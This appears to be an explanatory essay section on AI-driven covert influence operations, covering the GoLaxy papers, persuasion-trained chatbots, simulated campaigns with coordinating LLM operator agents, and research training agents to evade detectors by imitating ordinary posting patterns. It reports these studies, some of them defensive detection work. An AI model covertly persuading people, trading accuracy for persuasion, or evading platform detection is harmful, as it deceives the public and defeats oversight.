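Agents can write a million versions of a message in an afternoon, but finding enough real readers to test them is harder. Reliably telling a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.3% takes nearly 40,000 views, so a million such tests would take 40 billion. If 1,000 personas each published a post that 200 real people saw, they would collect 200,000 views, enough for five tests. Careless automation would also copy many messages that won by luck, since about 50,000 of a million tests between equally good messages would seem to find a winner.

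Agents would have some advantages over a human team. They could pool results from many small tests, retest apparent winners and read every reply, and a reply that explains why someone doubts a claim is more useful than a click. But people choose whether to reply, so those who do may not resemble the majority who saw the post and said nothing. Faster testing might not have helped the Internet Research Agency much, since more tests on its Twitter audience would mainly have shown what strong Republicans like.

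Harassment suits automation better, because an agent could check every hour whether a critic has stopped posting, a result that Chinese police operators already reported by hand. Schroeder and colleagues describe AI swarms that adjust their abuse to the victim's responses until the victim withdraws from public life.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for Africa, reports that the parts of such a system existed by October 2026, but there was no proof that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use. It distinguishes a swarm from a person who manages many accounts with AI's help. Nearly every operation that OpenAI has exposed is of the second kind.

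### GoLaxy's claims

The closest thing to a blueprint came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 two Vanderbilt University researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, revealed 399 pages of its internal papers, which a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked. The papers, which they later put online as *The GoLaxy Documents*, describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects social media posts, profiles individual users and produces messages to suit them.

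The two researchers wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay first published in the *New York Times*, that A.I. propaganda was already operational and sophisticated. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or worked on Hong Kong or any election. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), a news report based on the same papers, was more cautious about what those papers prove.

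| Subject | What the papers contain | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The system itself | A claim that it can target people in real time and counterattack quickly | That it ever generated and spread propaganda automatically; the papers include no sample conversations |
| Hong Kong's 2020 security law | An account of tracking 180,000 Twitter accounts and pushing messages that played down dissent | Any effect on opinion |
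| Taiwan's 2024 election | Messages that the company recommended in December 2023 | Who used them, if anyone did |
| The United States | Profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress | How detailed they are; American officials saw no GoLaxy operation there |

Most of the dated papers come from 2020, 2022 and 2023, before the language models that would make the system formidable. Brett Goldstein explained on the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) that the older designs used conventional neural networks. He and Benson had inferred the move to generative AI partly from the company's website, which advertised a partnership with the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Their inference about where the company was heading is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of a working swarm.

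Brett Goldstein was struck by line after line in GoLaxy's papers about keeping accounts hidden and not losing them. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a study of the Chinese industry for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, describes how the company gave up posting in bulk. Each persona instead used one device, a stable internet address and a fixed time zone, as an ordinary person would. Such accounts are harder to detect but take more work to run, so the company lost some of the scale that automation was supposed to provide. It also struggled to create personas on Facebook and was short of money. Ohlberg reports that the accounts researchers found were at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be still mostly in testing.

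Much of the industry's business is in China, where officials can damage their careers by letting online anger grow out of control. Thousands of government offices therefore pay firms to watch for it and sometimes to steer the discussion. One firm's "smart" commenting system mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Such software automates the kind of quotas that the Social Design Agency set for its writers, and could do so without any better evidence of what readers think.

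### A chatbot that learned from changed minds

A chatbot can become more persuasive if someone measures how its conversations change people's opinions. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did this on a scale that a covert operator probably could not match. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults gave their views on political questions, most of them talked to one of 19 language models, and then they answered again. The team used some of these conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

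Training of this kind raised the persuasive effect by up to 51%. A chatbot that had moved people six points on a 100-point scale, for example, would then move them about nine. Instructions on how to argue raised the effect by up to 27%, and the most successful instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims about 78% of the time under other instructions but 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information. A covert campaign might gladly accept this loss of accuracy, which would worry an honest one.

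Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less, adding under one point. GoLaxy's main selling point was its profiles of individual users, so if the finding holds outside the experiment, the company was investing in one of the weaker methods.

The conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A chatbot can ask a person what their objection is, answer it, and see from the next reply whether the answer helped, so it gets feedback several times within a few minutes. A post makes the same case to everyone, and its writer may get no feedback because a reader with an objection can scroll on. People also have to pay attention to take part in a conversation.

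Getting that attention is the hard part for an operator. Hackenburg's participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for pay, but a persona on X has to get a stranger to answer at all and then keep talking for several turns. Political views barely moved in the field experiment that exposed people to hidden AI persuasion for eight weeks. Still, a persuasion-trained model would spare an operator the expense of measuring people's opinions, because it would already have learned from people whose opinions somebody else had measured.

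### Ten thousand simulated citizens

Operators and researchers who lack a real audience can simulate one. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the *Science* article, built an artificial social network for studying campaigns. In the main experiments, 10,000 "civilians", each with a persona and a place in the network, read and wrote posts. In half of the runs, 1,000 campaign accounts joined them. A manager agent, which never posted in public, reviewed the campaign's progress and sent the accounts new guidance. For each experiment, the researchers ran 13 matched pairs, one run with the campaign and one without, and compared how far the civilians' views moved on a scale from 0 to 10.

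Views moved in the intended direction every time. Support for eating insects rose by 0.132 and trust in Russia by 0.130 more than without the campaign, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.336 more. On a scale of 100 these are shifts of 1.3, 1.3 and 3.4 points, which look plausible beside the one point or so that a real campaign advertisement achieves. But the researchers' own rule for changing a civilian's mind largely determined their size. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, the program calculated

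change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal weight × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model judged the post's persuasiveness and direction, and how confident it was. Olejnik and colleagues chose the update rate, and halving it would have halved the change in the civilian's view from each encounter. They state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

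The campaign also had an unusually large presence. It ran one in 11 accounts, and about half of the civilians interacted with at least one of its accounts or posts. By comparison, the Internet Research Agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 items in users' Facebook feeds.

The experiment could not show whether trial and error helped, because the researchers compared a campaign that could revise its guidance with no campaign at all, rather than with one that kept its first plan. They did find a familiar problem in the simulation. Views on Russia and on eating insects shifted by almost the same amount, but the simulated civilians wrote about Russia roughly three times as often, so anyone judging the campaign by the amount of discussion would have thought the message about Russia far more successful.

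### Agents that know their teammates

A smaller simulation comes closer to testing the feedback itself. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put ten operator agents among 40 ordinary ones and told the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Half of the ordinary agents already agreed with the campaign. The researchers varied what the operators knew and ran each version three times.

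| What the operators knew | Reposts that went to teammates' posts | Original posts on the network with the hashtag | Reposts by ordinary agents, per operator post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 82% | 42% | 0.75 |
| The goal and who their teammates were | 96% | 47% | 1.02 |
| Both, plus a regular strategy vote | 94% | 54% | 1.19 |

In the last version, the operators received figures on their recent performance every five rounds, proposed changes and adopted the most popular ones. This organised trial and error raised ordinary agents' reposts by 17% over the version without these meetings. Telling the operators who their teammates were had already raised reposts by 36%. With only three runs of each version, some of these differences may be chance. The strategies the operators agreed on were ordinary, such as boosting posts that had done well and repeating the same phrases.

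Supporters took up the hashtag almost at once, and opponents much more slowly. As coordination improved, the operators got more reposts, but from the same sort of agents. Orlando and colleagues note that an agent could use the hashtag without endorsing the campaign.

The operators showed that language models readily cooperate without being told to. But accounts are conspicuous when more than nine in ten of their reposts are of one another's posts, and a platform looking for a hidden network would start with them.

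### Operators against detectors

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, set simulated operators against detectors. They first showed that existing detectors, which learn from campaigns that platforms have already removed, do poorly on operations by a different state. They measured this with F1, a score that falls when a detector misses operators or raises false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of operators and ordinary users. Detectors scored 0.84 to 0.92 on operations by the state they had been trained on, but 0.52 to 0.55 on another state's operations, barely better than guessing, even though none of those operators had been trying to evade them.

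Tian and Rizoiu then built agents that imitated accounts from the removed campaigns. At each step an agent chose the emotion of its next post, whether to write or repost, and how long to wait, and a language model supplied the text. The detector monitored the account and either flagged it, cleared it or kept monitoring. Training alternated between the agents and the detector. Some agents were rewarded for evading detection, some for predicted engagement and some for both.

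Training agents to seek engagement mostly made them easier to catch. They learned to repost highly emotional material about once a minute, while the accounts they imitated waited about ten minutes between reposts. The removed campaigns had been caught doing the same rapid, emotional reposting. During this training, a fixed detector's score rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Of the agents trained only to avoid detection, the most successful had first practised against a fixed detector. They learned to wait longer and repost less, as ordinary users do.

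Reach and secrecy conflict in the simulation, but an operator who learns to hide first gives up less. When agents with the same early practice in hiding then trained for escape and engagement together, they lost only three points of the 32-point gain in survival and still drew more predicted reactions.

Finally the researchers trained one detector against all these agents, from the easiest to the hardest. They compared it with a detector that had seen only the removed campaigns:

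| Test | Trained on removed campaigns | Trained on adaptive agents too |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts from familiar campaigns | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Later campaigns by familiar states | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| States the detector had never seen | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Agents that had learned to evade a detector first | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Against adaptive agents, the share of operators missed fell from 43% with the older detector to 15% with the new one. The 43% probably includes some easy opponents, because the older detector's scores against the hardest agents imply that it missed nearly all of them. On unfamiliar states, the new detector was only slightly better than the best published rival, scoring 0.81 against 0.79. When the researchers trained new evasive agents against the finished detector, it missed 18% to 23% of them, so an operator who kept adapting could evade it somewhat more often.

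False alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform than these scores suggest. The detector wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts. If one account in 1,000 belonged to an operation, a search of a million accounts would catch 850 of the 1,000 operation accounts and wrongly flag about 99,900 ordinary ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an operation. A platform could use such a detector to choose accounts for staff to review, but not to remove accounts automatically.

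Other evidence also suggests that behaviour gives operators away more reliably than text does. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency among some 12,000 users. After only three actions, a detector based on an account's pattern of activity scored 0.91, and one based on its text scored 0.74. The Russian accounts tended to start new discussions, whereas newcomers usually reply to existing ones. A language model can correct an operator's English, but it would need separate instructions or training to behave like a newcomer. GoLaxy's fixed time zones were a step towards this.

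These results concern accounts that people or fairly simple programs ran before language models were widely available. Tian and Rizoiu's 20 Twitter campaigns come from releases between October 2018 and February 2021. In their contest, "engagement" is another model's prediction of how many reactions a post would draw. No person saw the agents' posts, so the posts could not change anyone's opinion. In the other two simulations, the readers were also language models, which may accept arguments that a tired person would ignore.

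Newer data would help, but outside researchers have lost their main source. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, analysed 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021, and note that the company, now X, no longer provides the archive. X has also stopped showing which app sent each post, which had helped the researchers link accounts under common control. X would have the records needed to recognise an AI swarm on its platform, but most independent researchers would still be training their detectors on accounts from before ChatGPT.
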